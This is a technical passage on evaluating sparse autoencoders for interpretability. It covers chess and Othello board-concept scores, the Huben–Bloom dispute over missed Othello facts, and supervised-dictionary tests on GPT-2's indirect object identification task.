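A score of 1 would mean that every property has a latent that detects it perfectly. As written, the formula lets each property use its own threshold, although the paper's text describes choosing one threshold for the whole set. Using a single threshold can lower the score but not raise it.

*Board reconstruction* measures how much of a position the latents reveal together. Using 1,000 games, the researchers label each latent with every property for which its precision is at least 0.95. A latent may receive several labels or none, and it needs no minimum recall. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a property holds whenever at least one latent with that label fires. They then compare the predicted board with the real one:

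$$\text{reconstruction} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{\mathbf{x} \in D} \max_t F_1(\text{predicted board};\, \text{true board})$$

where *D* is the set of test positions. The precision rule suits latents that respond to a group of pieces. A latent that fires only when White has both a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3 is a reliable sign of each piece, even though it misses every position with only one of them. An earlier Othello report had looked for latents that each matched one fact about the board, and found them for only 9 of 180 facts.

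An invented example with 100 positions shows how the scores differ. The three properties are a white knight on f3 (true in 40 positions), a white pawn on e4 (50) and a white bishop on c4 (20). Latent 1 fires in 30 positions and latent 2 in 25. For each latent and property, the table gives the number of firings at which the property holds and the F1 score. F1 is twice that number, divided by the sum of the latent's total firings and the number of positions in which the property holds.

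| | Knight on f3 | Pawn on e4 | Bishop on c4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 (30 firings) | 30 (F1 0.86) | 30 (F1 0.75) | 6 (F1 0.24) |
| Latent 2 (25 firings) | 10 (F1 0.31) | 14 (F1 0.37) | 15 (F1 0.67) |

The best scores for the three properties are 0.86, 0.75 and 0.67, and coverage is their average, 0.76. Latent 1 supplies two of these scores, because the formula allows the same latent to be used for more than one property.

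For board reconstruction, latent 1 receives the labels "knight on f3" and "pawn on e4" because its precision for both is 1. Latent 2 receives no label because its precision for the bishop is only 15/25, or 0.60. In one position, all three pieces are present and both latents fire. The method predicts the knight and the pawn but misses the bishop, so precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.80. In a second position, only the knight is present and neither latent fires, so the predicted board is empty and F1 is 0. The average F1 is 0.40. Latent 2 raises coverage considerably but does not improve board reconstruction.

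Combining latents in this way can add up their errors, because latents that are each precise may fire correctly on the same positions but wrongly on different ones. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule, with a precision threshold of 0.8, on a network that plays a sorting game. For concepts about which bucket the network chose, the combined latents caught every case, but their joint precision was only 0.51. Board reconstruction penalises such errors because its F1 score counts false alarms on the test games.

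Karvonen and colleagues also had to prevent latents from scoring well just by tracking the move number. Early in a game most pieces are still on their starting squares, so much of the board can be guessed from the number of moves played. The chess scores therefore ignore pieces on their starting squares. An SAE trained after the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on board reconstruction with those pieces included and 0.01 without them. The score of the linear probes fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. Shi and colleagues looked for a comparable control in benchmarks for ordinary language models and found none.

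### Scores for piece positions

The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations taken after the sixth layer. For comparison, they trained SAEs on networks with the same architecture but random weights, and linear probes on the trained networks. The table shows the best result for piece positions from each of these three groups.

| | SAE, untrained network | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
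|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess: reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello: coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello: reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Most of what the SAEs capture must come from what the networks learned, because the scores on untrained networks are far lower. Reconstruction is much higher than coverage, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the many latents that detect groups of pieces. The SAEs score lower than the probes on both measures, though the probes had the advantage of being trained with labels, each to detect its own property. The probes' near-perfect scores still show that the activations contain almost the whole position in linear form, so missing information cannot explain the SAEs' low coverage.

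In the paper's appendix, which lists scores for individual chess concepts, the best SAE results for piece positions are 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. The paper does not explain why these differ from 0.48 and 0.85. The published Othello coverage score of 0.52 may be too low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reused the evaluation code and found that it divides the total by 192, the number of properties including empty squares, although only 128 properties can earn a score. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 0.67. If Karvonen and colleagues calculated their score in the same way, 0.52 corresponds to about 0.78 on a scale that runs to 1. SAEs would then match single facts much better in Othello than in chess.

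Dictionaries with 8,192 latents matched the board better than those with 4,096, a difference that did not show up in the label-free scores. Karvonen and colleagues had expected larger dictionaries to be better, so they took this as a sign that their own scores measure something useful. However, coverage uses the best latent for each property, and doubling the dictionary size doubles the number of candidates, which alone could explain some of the improvement. This is less of a problem for board reconstruction, because a latent that was labelled by chance would make mistakes on the test games.

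The researchers used the scores to assess a new training method, *p-annealing*, as well. It replaces the usual sparsity penalty with

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f_1(\mathbf{x})^p + f_2(\mathbf{x})^p + \dots\bigr)$$

and lowers *p* from 1 to 0.2 during training. With a small *p*, a strongly active latent costs little more than a weakly active one, so the penalty comes close to counting the active latents. Standard SAEs trained in this way had better coverage than those trained with the usual penalty. The comparison with *gated* SAEs, which use separate calculations to decide whether a latent fires and how strongly, is less clear. One passage of the paper calls the coverage of the two types comparable, while another reports clear improvements for p-annealing. Gated SAEs need 50% more computation each time they run.

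### Strategy concepts

Scores vary much more for the strategy concepts. The table gives the best SAE scores for seven of them on the trained network and, in the last column, the best coverage on the untrained network.

| Concept | Linear probe | Coverage | Reconstruction | Coverage, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| *En passant* capture available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
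| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Squares under threat | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The result for *en passant* is impressive. This pawn capture is legal for only one move, immediately after an opposing pawn advances two squares and lands beside one of the player's own, yet an SAE trained without labels learned a latent for it. The untrained network scored 0.06, so the latent is unlikely to be merely picking up a simple pattern in the text.

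The high score for having a queen is much weaker evidence, since an SAE on the untrained network does almost as well. Players usually still have their queens early in the game, so the move number largely predicts this property. "Player can give check" also scores almost the same on both networks, which may be partly due to how F1 is calculated. A latent that fires in every position has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share *q* of positions in which the property holds, so its F1 score is 2*q*/(1 + *q*). If a check were available in 35% of positions, such a latent would score 0.52 while carrying no information about the board. But it would fail the 0.95 precision rule, and the reconstruction score for this concept is only 0.03 on the untrained network.

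Even the linear probes do poorly on forks and pins. They score below 0.95 on six of the 14 strategy concepts, and Karvonen and colleagues infer that the network does not represent these six linearly. They leave open whether it represents them nonlinearly or not at all. Without the probe scores, a coverage of 0.33 for pins would look like a failure of the SAE.

A perfect score can mislead too. In a five-day project, Kutasov and Steinberg examined 30 latents that the original evaluation had marked as perfect detectors of check. Many responded only to narrower situations, such as check from a knight, or from a rook or queen to the side of the king. Chess notation marks a checking move with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+". The sign is redundant, because the moves already determine whether the king is in check. When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted it, the 30 latents almost never fired.

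In ordinary game records, "the player is in check" and "the last move ended in a plus sign" are true in nearly the same positions, so no F1 score calculated on those records can distinguish them. Comparison with an untrained network doesn't reveal the problem either. Probes on that network score 0.00 on check, presumably because the plus sign comes several characters before the point of measurement and only a trained network carries the information forward. The trained network can also compute check from the moves, since it predicts the plus sign correctly about 97% of the time. It makes some use of this information even when the sign is missing. The latents for check don't activate then, but about 60% of the network's moves are still legal, compared with nearly 100% normally. Activating these latents artificially makes a king move much more likely, so they do affect the network's play, but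 they seem to depend on the written sign more than on the position of the pieces.

### What the lists leave out

Karvonen and colleagues concede that lists based on their own knowledge of the games may miss important properties. Karvonen's earlier work on the same chess network suggests that player skill is one of them. A linear probe could tell whether a game's players were rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 70.2% on a network with random weights. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a direction for high skill to the activations raised the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 15.7% to 31.3%. The network therefore represents the players' skill and its moves depend on it, but neither concept set includes skill, so a latent that tracked it perfectly would not raise either score.

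The researchers also warn that their scores apply only to chess and Othello. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) widened the choice of games by building a set of Othello-like games that share a notation but differ in their rules. They trained single networks on several of these games at once. Probes trained on one game could change the network's internal representation of the board in a second game almost as effectively as probes trained on the second game. Researchers could use such a network to test whether an SAE finds one set of latents for the shared board or a separate set for each game.

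Cao and colleagues tested whether the original Othello network's activations reveal illegal moves. They inserted illegal moves into recorded games and measured the distance between the activations at each move and the next. This distance tends to be shorter than usual after an illegal move. A score based on this pattern ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then measured the same distance in the latents of eight types of SAE. Several types did better than the raw activations, and the best, a gated SAE, reached 75%. A linear probe trained with labels reached 94%.

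The study used coverage, board reconstruction and two label-free scores to find a good configuration of each type of SAE. It then set a common L0 target of about 219 and took the dictionary of each type closest to it. Board reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94 across the eight chosen dictionaries, but Cao and colleagues do not report whether those with higher scores were also better at detecting illegal moves. The gated SAE's success therefore shows that some dictionaries make illegal moves easier to detect, but not that coverage or reconstruction can identify those dictionaries in advance.

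### Starting from the latents

Coverage is measured by looking for a latent that matches each listed concept, so it leaves out latents that match none of them. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, started from the latents instead, using a 6-layer network trained on random games on a 6×6 board. For each latent, Zhang trained a decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to predict when the latent fires. The questions are about roughly 700 facts about the game, including the owner of each square, the discs just flipped, recent moves and the number of legal moves. The latent's score is the F1 of the tree's predictions.

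The method builds on *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which fitted decision trees to the network's own neurons. Trees can express combinations that coverage ignores. For example, one tree describes a latent that fires when neither of two particular squares has been played. Many of the clearest latents respond to a single unplayed square. Discs never leave the board in Othello, so an unplayed square is always empty, except for the four central squares, which start occupied. The 2024 list leaves out empty squares, so if the 8×8 network has similar latents, they receive no credit under that list.

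In the first layer, a tree predicted 35.8% of the SAE latents with an F1 above 0.99. This share fell at every layer, to 6.8% in the sixth. The number of such latents dropped from 221 in the first layer to 47 in the fifth, then rose to 280 in the sixth, where the SAE had many more latents in use. Zhang interprets the falling share as a shift from simple facts about squares to the more complicated calculation of legal moves. The earlier study of neurons instead found most of the rule-like neurons in the later layers. The two results are compatible, because a single neuron may mix several features that an SAE separates.

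Zhang's F1 scores are not directly comparable with coverage. Each tree's data was split equally between positions where the latent fired and positions where it did not, but most latents fire rarely in real games. If a latent fires in 1% of positions, and a tree catches 99% of these and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others, the tree's F1 on balanced data is 0.99. In 10,000 ordinary positions, the same tree would correctly predict 99 firings and give 99 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.66. The trees can also be up to ten questions deep, and Zhang notes that many of the deeper ones are too complicated for a person to understand.

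To find out why some latents are hard to explain, Zhang also tried random forests, which combine the predictions of 100 trees. For 20.0% of the SAE latents, neither a single tree nor a forest reached an F1 of 0.90. Zhang concludes that the list of facts is the main obstacle, since more powerful classifiers using the same facts helped with only 7.7% of latents. That is plausible for some of the remaining latents, but a latent that mixes unrelated features, or matches no feature of the network, could be just as hard to predict from any reasonable list. More than half of the latents in this comparison came from the sixth layer, where the SAE's latents were hardest to interpret, so the overall figure mostly reflects that layer.

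## Whether a missed concept counts against the method or the concept list

In the scores for board games, a listed concept that no latent matches counts as a failure of the SAE, but the list may be at fault instead. The network may not represent that concept at all, or it may represent the same information in another form. To tell these cases apart, we need to separate three claims about a concept that are easy to confuse.

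### True, readable and in use

The weakest claim about a concept is that it is true of the input. A short program can establish that there is a knight on f3 without running any network. A stronger claim is that the concept is readable, meaning a probe can recover it from the activations. The strongest is that the network uses the concept in the form the researcher stated. To test this, a researcher edits the activations so that the probe's prediction changes, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the network's output changes to match.

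A probe can partly read a concept from a network even when no part of the network uses it. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on an Othello network with random weights, and the probes got about 27% of squares wrong, compared with roughly half for always answering "empty".

A missed concept is strong evidence against a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only if the network uses that concept. Even then, counting the miss against the SAE assumes that a good method would give the concept its own latent.

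### Two descriptions of the same discs

The Othello network shows how much a result can depend on the wording of a concept. Linear probes failed on "black" and "white" but succeeded on "mine" and "yours". The network was the same in both cases, because *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, used the weights that Li and colleagues had released. The best linear probe for black, white and empty was right about 75.0% of the time, the best nonlinear probe for the same labels 98.7%, and the best linear probe for mine, yours and empty 99.6%.

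The 75% accuracy suggests no real success at detecting colour, because a probe could reach it by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty, so such a probe would be right on that half and on half of the rest. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a study of how to interpret probe accuracies, repeated the test on the released network and reached the same conclusion. Its linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, below the baseline that the placement of the discs alone could explain. Its linear probe for mine and theirs scored 98.6%, covering 92% of the distance between that baseline and the best achievable score.

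Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the relative description. They added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at every layer, as if one disc had changed sides, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors (illegal moves included plus legal moves left out) from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty", as if the disc had never been played, reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

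These edits show that the network uses its record of the board, but they cannot show whether it records discs as "black" and "white" or as "mine" and "yours". When Black is about to move, "black" and "mine" pick out the same discs, so turning a white disc black is the same change as turning "yours" into "mine". Li and colleagues' earlier edits, which used a nonlinear probe for black and white, worked almost as well, reducing errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The case for the relative description rests on other evidence. A single direction reads it accurately at every stage of the game. Some of the network's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves, also attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

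Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rules are the same for each, so black and white may not be the categories it uses, even though they seem obvious to someone looking at a board. Wattenberg gives the analogy of a network that computes gravitational force and contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher with "distance" on the concept list would call this a nonlinear representation. Another could reasonably list squared distance instead, since the force depends on it, and would find a linear representation.

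The same study unexpectedly found that linear probes could identify which discs the last move had flipped, with an F1 of up to 0.97. Subtracting the direction for "flipped" made the network play largely as if the disc had not changed sides, with 0.49 errors instead of 1.69. A list of piece positions leaves out the concept of a flipped disc, although the network makes some use of it.

The network also doesn't seem to rely on the complete board in every position. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the correct set of legal moves in a layer before the probes can read every square correctly. Most squares are full by then, so simpler clues may be enough to determine which of the remaining ones are legal. Editing the board still changes late-game moves as expected, so the network appears to combine more than one method.

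*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tests whether the activations contain a second representation of the board. The researchers trained a linear probe for each square on the activations after layer 5, and the probes were right 99.4% of the time. A probe with three possible answers depends on only two directions, because only the differences between its three scores matter. The researchers removed the part of every activation along those two directions and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, which they describe as no better than random, and they concluded that the representation of the board is unique.

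The fall is surprisingly large, since always answering "empty" should be right about half the time, and the number of moves played gives some clue to whether a square is full. The figure may be an average that gives the three answers equal weight, or the new probes may have trained badly. The probes that Nanda and colleagues trained on a random network scored only about 35%, against more than 70% for those of Li and colleagues. If the result holds, the network has no spare linear copy of a square's contents at that layer, though it could still have a nonlinear one. The result also doesn't show how the network divides the board into features. A feature for "b4 and c4 are both mine" could lie along the sum of the two single-square directions, so removing those directions would remove it too.

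### Latents that match a concept but do nothing

A match can also mislead. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on three artificial languages whose grammars they had written: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. Each network produced valid strings more than 99% of the time. SAEs that kept a fixed number of latents active learned latents that matched concepts in the grammars, including one for adjectives. SAEs trained with the usual sparsity penalty consistently failed to produce interpretable latents.

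In the arithmetic language, an operator comes before the expressions it applies to, so two expressions must follow "plus" and one more must follow "plus 3". One latent fired exactly when a single expression was still missing. If the network relied on this latent to decide when to stop, holding it at a high or low value should have made the network stop too early or too late. Menon and colleagues tried this on four unfinished sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. The network added exactly the number needed each time, whether they held the latent at its largest value, at zero or at the negative of its largest value.

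Forcing the latent for adjectives up or down also had essentially no effect on the mix of words or on how many sentences were grammatical. Only a noun can follow an adjective in this small grammar, so the intervention should have changed how often nouns appeared.

A network that almost always completes its expressions correctly very probably keeps some count of what is missing. It therefore probably uses the concept, even though it does not rely on the latent that matches it. Menon and colleagues conclude that the latent is only correlated with the concept. Alternatively, several latents may carry the count together, so that changing one has little effect. In either case, evaluating the SAE by F1 score would have counted the feature as found when the SAE had found at most part of it.

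Their proposed remedy is to add a term to the SAE's training loss. Let **l**₁ and **l**₂ be the latent values for two similar words in a sequence, and let *g* be the part of the network that turns latent values into predictions. The new term pushes training towards

$$g\bigl(\lambda\,\mathbf{l}_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{l}_2\bigr) \approx \lambda\, g(\mathbf{l}_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(\mathbf{l}_2)$$

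for random values of λ between 0 and 1. In words, mixing the latents of two words should mix the predictions in the same proportions. With this term, the SAEs learned latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output in the expected way, though strong changes also made more sentences ungrammatical.

Menon and colleagues found no such latents for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, or in the other two languages. In the English grammar, the options after an adjective, verb or adverb are always the same, while those after a noun depend on whether it is the subject or the object. They suggest that their training term favours concepts with a simple, nearly linear effect on the output. The absence of a noun latent from such an SAE would therefore be evidence about the training term more than about the network.

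In full-sized language models, a latent's effect can also vary with context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B's activations in many contexts and recorded how the model's predictions changed. Few latents had a consistent effect that a single direction could describe. Latents tied to stored facts, such as a city's country, had more orderly effects than latents involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. This makes sense because the effect of copying depends on the word being copied. A latent can therefore affect the output without having one fixed effect to compare with a concept.

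### The report of 9 facts out of 180

One dispute over missed concepts began in March 2024, when Robert Huben published a test of an SAE on a model trained to play Othello. Huben reasoned that researchers could name the board's concepts in advance, that people find these concepts natural, and that probes had already shown them to be present in the model's activations. If SAEs found the concepts, that would be some evidence that SAEs could find important features in language models. If they didn't, Othello would be a good place to improve the method.

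Huben trained a new network with the same architecture as the original, but on 640,000 games instead of 20 million. About 5% of its top predictions were illegal, compared with 0.01% for the original. There were 192 candidate facts, since each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold the current player's disc or hold the opponent's. Huben scored probes and latents by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector gives a higher reading in a random position where the fact holds than in a random position where it does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Linear probes at layer 6 reached the 0.9 threshold for all the facts except the 12 about the four central squares. The other 180 became the reference concept set.

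The SAE had 1,024 latents, about 122 of them active at a time, and left 17% of the variance unexplained. Nine latents passed the threshold, each detecting whether a different square was empty. That is the easiest kind of fact to compute, because it can be read directly from the list of moves. The best latent for a disc's owner scored 0.86, and it was for a corner, where discs can never change sides. Huben repeated the training ten times with different random starting points, and the successes again clustered around the centre of the board and in the corners.

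Readers of the report suggested training the SAE on an earlier layer and giving it separate directions for detecting latents and for rebuilding the activation. Most SAEs learn two such sets, but Huben had used one for both purposes. With separate sets, a latent's detection direction can tilt away from overlapping features, which reduces interference. Training on layer 3 raised the number of successes to as many as 30, and separate directions gave a further small improvement. Huben revised the headline figure to 33 of 180 facts. Almost none of the 33 lay in the ring of squares between the edge and the squares around the centre.

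### Four premises and the objections to them

The inference from this result to a flaw in SAEs relies on four premises:

1. The network's activations encode the 180 facts.
2. The network uses the facts in that form, one square at a time.
3. A good method gives each such fact a latent of its own.
4. Huben's SAE was trained well enough to be a fair example of the method.

Some critics doubted that the network encoded the facts clearly, because it was weak. Its probes got 10% of squares wrong, compared with 0.5% in earlier work on better-trained networks. Huben replied that the probes had still found the facts, so it was worth knowing that the SAE had not. Huben also asked whether large language models would qualify if SAEs worked only on sufficiently trained networks. Another team soon removed much of the doubt by reporting very similar results from SAEs of several sizes, with several sparsity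 penalties, trained on layer 6 of Li and colleagues' original network.

The training of the SAE was a more serious weakness. Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, objected to the shared weights and to the lack of a constant offset in the reconstruction. Another critic thought the SAE might need 10 or 100 times as much data. Huben had not checked how well the network played when it ran on the SAE's reconstructions. Some readers found 122 active latents too many, though Huben pointed out that a perfect square-by-square description would need 64, one for each square, before counting anything else.

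The rise from 9 to 33 shows that the original figure understated what SAEs could do. A follow-up experiment on layer 3 of the same network tested several other ways of making the latents sparse. An SAE with no sparsity penalty found 1 fact, one with the usual penalty found 29, and one with the best alternative found 45. That alternative kept the 70 strongest latents for each position and shrank the others instead of setting them to zero. Better training helps a good deal, but even the best SAE had no matching latent for three quarters of the list.

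Bloom mainly objected to the assumption that the network uses the facts one square at a time. "You don't get to pick the ontology", Bloom wrote, meaning that researchers cannot decide in advance which units a network uses. A probe shows only that the information is there. Researchers would need to know more about how the network computes its moves before expecting a latent for each fact, and many different descriptions could support the same predictions. Bloom did expect to find one concept, "this square is a legal move", because the network has to output it. Huben found latents that seemed to detect legal moves, but some actually detected empty squares. The two are easy to confuse because every legal move is to an empty square and many empty squares are legal moves.

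The experiments that edit single squares answer part of this objection. They show that the network's moves depend on the contents of individual squares, so those contents are not just a by-product that a probe can detect. But editing one square would also change any larger unit that included it, so the network could store "these three discs are yours" as one feature and still respond correctly.

The answer also depends on the layer. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) trained dictionaries on what each component of an Othello network adds to the activations, instead of on the running total. Components in the early and middle layers had many latents for single facts, such as "f-1 is opponent's piece". Later components had many latents for empty squares and legal moves. This agrees with the improvement Huben saw on moving from layer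 6 to layer 3, and suggests that part of the original failure came from looking for facts about single squares in a layer where the network had already begun combining them. The study lists examples of each kind of latent but does not count how many squares they cover, so it does not show that the middle layers have a latent for every fact.

### Why sparsity favours combinations

Bloom also challenged the idea that a good SAE would give each fact its own latent even if the network did store the facts separately. An earlier example showed that the sparsity penalty can favour merging two features that always occur together. It also rewards latents for combinations of facts that coincide only some of the time. Suppose that the network represents two facts, A and B, by directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when its fact holds. One dictionary has a latent for A and a latent for B. Another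 has three latents, for A without B, for B without A, and for both together. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, but they incur different penalties:

| Facts that hold | Separate latents: number active | Separate latents: penalty | Combined latents: number active | Combined latents: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |

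The combined dictionary never has a higher penalty, and it has a lower one whenever both facts hold. But it needs an extra latent, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly, so an SAE has room only for the common ones. Othello has many common combinations because its rules tend to produce lines of discs of one colour. Huben noticed one latent that fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs, and more weakly when the squares from E2 to E6 did.

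Combinations do badly on Huben's test. Suppose that B holds in half of the positions where A does. The latent for both facts then fires in half of the positions where A holds and never where it does not. In general, a latent with recall *r*, no false alarms and a constant strength when it fires has

$$\text{AUROC} = r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r) = \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

because it wins every comparison in which it fires and ties the rest. With *r* = 0.5 the score is 0.75, and passing the threshold of 0.9 would take a recall of at least 0.8. Neither the latent for "A and B" nor the one for "A without B" would count as a success, although A holds exactly when one of them fires. A dictionary that divided every fact in this way would score 0 out of 180 while containing the whole board.

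Bloom predicted from the argument that sets of latents should detect facts about the board much better than single latents do. Karvonen and colleagues published their two scores within months, and the large gap between coverage and board reconstruction in both games agrees with the prediction. Their Othello SAEs also matched single facts better than Huben's result would suggest, and the difference is larger if the published coverage is too low for the reason Cao and colleagues identified.

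The gap shows that SAE latents often stand for combinations of facts, but it cannot show where the combinations come from. If the network stores the facts separately and the sparsity penalty combines them, the SAE has misdescribed the network and the miss counts against the method. If the network itself uses the combinations, the miss counts against the concept list.

There is some evidence that later layers do use bundles. In their study of rule-based neurons, Singh and colleagues found that short decision trees accurately predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Typical rules combine several squares. For example, a rule may require that one square is empty, the next holds an opponent's disc and the one beyond it holds the player's own, which makes a move to the empty square legal. The network still chose legal moves reliably when the researchers replaced such neurons with the trees'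 predictions, but much less reliably when they removed the neurons. A latent for such a pattern at layer 5 or 6 may well be correct even though a square-by-square list doesn't include it.

This defence is weaker in the middle layers, where dictionaries do find latents for some single squares and the network has had fewer layers in which to combine them. If the network represents one square's contents as a separate feature, it would be odd if it represented the neighbouring square quite differently. Yet Huben's improved SAE found facts about squares near the centre and at the edge but missed nearly all those in between. Differences in how often combinations occur might explain this pattern, but nobody has shown that they do. The Othello evidence therefore indicates that many of the misses at layer 6 are due to the concept list, and that some of those at layer 3 are probably due to the SAE.

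### Huben's reply about safety

Huben accepted that researchers cannot choose a network's units, and reworded the report's boldest claims after Bloom called them exaggerated. But Huben thought the result mattered even if the SAE's latents described the network faithfully. Suppose a network contains one description of its world that people can understand and another that they cannot. An SAE might find many latents that make sense individually and still miss the description people can understand. Huben meant the report as a single demonstration that this could happen. Missing that description would matter little in a board game, but it could be dangerous in a very capable AI system whose intentions people wanted to check.

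This argument requires much less than the original one. It requires only that a readable description exists, that the description has some bearing on what the network does, and that the SAE doesn't give it to the user. The network doesn't have to use each fact separately, and a perfect method doesn't have to give each fact a latent. The ablation result, if correct, slightly changes how the argument applies to Othello, because the two descriptions would have to be two ways of dividing the same information rather than separate linear copies of the board.

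Anyone who wants to know about the board can train a probe, but probes work only for concepts that someone has thought of and can label. Researchers use SAEs largely to find the others. Board reconstruction also depends on knowing the concept in advance. The latents together contain most of the position, but Karvonen and colleagues needed a program that already had the correct position to work out which latents stood for which squares. Without one, a person reading through the dictionary would see latents for scattered groups of discs and might never realise that together they represented a board.

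## Supervised dictionaries as the standard of comparison

Fault in the Othello dispute was hard to assign, partly because no one had tested Huben's list of single squares as a description of the network. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) proposed testing such a list before using it to judge SAEs. They take a task whose mechanism researchers already understand and use labels to compute a dictionary with one vector for each value of each relevant attribute. If this *supervised dictionary* passes several tests on the network, it becomes the standard for judging SAEs on the same task. Researchers can run the same tests on SAEs because both an SAE and a supervised dictionary rebuild the activation as a sum of vectors, which a linear probe does not do.

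### A task with a known mechanism

The main task is *indirect object identification*. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe the names in such a sentence:

- IO, the indirect object, is the name that occurs once (Mary).
- S, the subject, is the name that occurs twice (John).
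- Pos, the position, records whether IO comes before or after S in the opening clause (here, before).

Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced the model's behaviour on this task to 26 attention heads. In simplified form, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice and record the name and its place in the sentence. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence as a signal not to attend to John. Heads called *name movers* then attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.

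Makelov and colleagues generated sentences from three templates and 216 names. GPT-2 Small completed about 91% of them correctly. Their main measure is the *logit difference*, the log-probability of the IO name minus that of the S name. It averages about 3.3, so "Mary" is typically about 27 times as probable as "John". The logit difference can also show changes too small to alter the model's top prediction.

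### Building the dictionary from labels

The supervised dictionary approximates each activation as the average activation plus one vector for each attribute:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}] + \mathbf{u}_{\text{IO = Mary}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{S = John}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{Pos = IO first}}$$

Each vector is a conditional mean minus the overall mean:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{IO = Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid \text{IO = Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]$$

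To compute the vector for Mary as the indirect object, the researchers averaged the activations over all sentences in which Mary is the indirect object, then subtracted the average over all sentences. Mary appears with many different subjects and in both positions, so the effects of subject and position average out. They used 20,000 sentences to compute the vectors and another 5,000 to test them. Each head has its own dictionary, which contains 434 vectors (216 for the possible indirect objects, 216 for the possible subjects and two for the positions) and uses three at a time.

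The averaging works because the attributes vary independently. If Mary usually appeared with John, Mary's vector would include part of John's. For such data, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares. Averaging does protect against including an attribute that no linear probe could read from the activations, because with enough data that attribute's vectors shrink to zero. It doesn't protect against listing the same attribute twice, so it would add that attribute's vectors twice.

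Each vector always enters the sum at full strength, whereas an SAE can vary the strength of its latents. A fixed strength works for names, which are either in the sentence or not, but would work less well for a property that comes in degrees.

### Testing the dictionary on the network

The *sufficiency* test resembles the loss recovered metric. It replaces the activations in a group of heads with their reconstructions, and the score is the resulting average logit difference divided by the normal average of 3.3.

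The *necessity* test does the reverse, removing the reconstruction and keeping whatever it missed. The researchers replace **x** with the average activation plus the error, **x** − **x̂**. If the error contains nothing useful for the task, the model should do as badly as it does when the average activation alone replaces **x**. Let *D* be the model's normal average logit difference, *D*_mean its value with the average activation, and *D*_error its value with the average plus the error. The score is

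$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\lvert D_{\text{error}} - D_{\text{mean}} \rvert}{\lvert D - D_{\text{mean}} \rvert}$$

If the three values were 3.3, 0.8 and 1.3, the score would be 1 − 0.5/2.5, or 0.8. The researchers use the average activation instead of zeros because it preserves what all the sentences share, such as their grammar, so the test isolates information about the names.

The third test is *control by editing*. To change the indirect object from Mary to Mike, the researchers subtract one vector and add another:

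$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{edited}} = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{IO = Mary}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{IO = Mike}}$$

For comparison, they run the model on the same sentence with "Mike" in place of "Mary" and copy the resulting activations into the original run. *Edit accuracy* is the share of cases in which the two interventions produce the same next word. They edit whole groups of heads because changing a single head has little effect.

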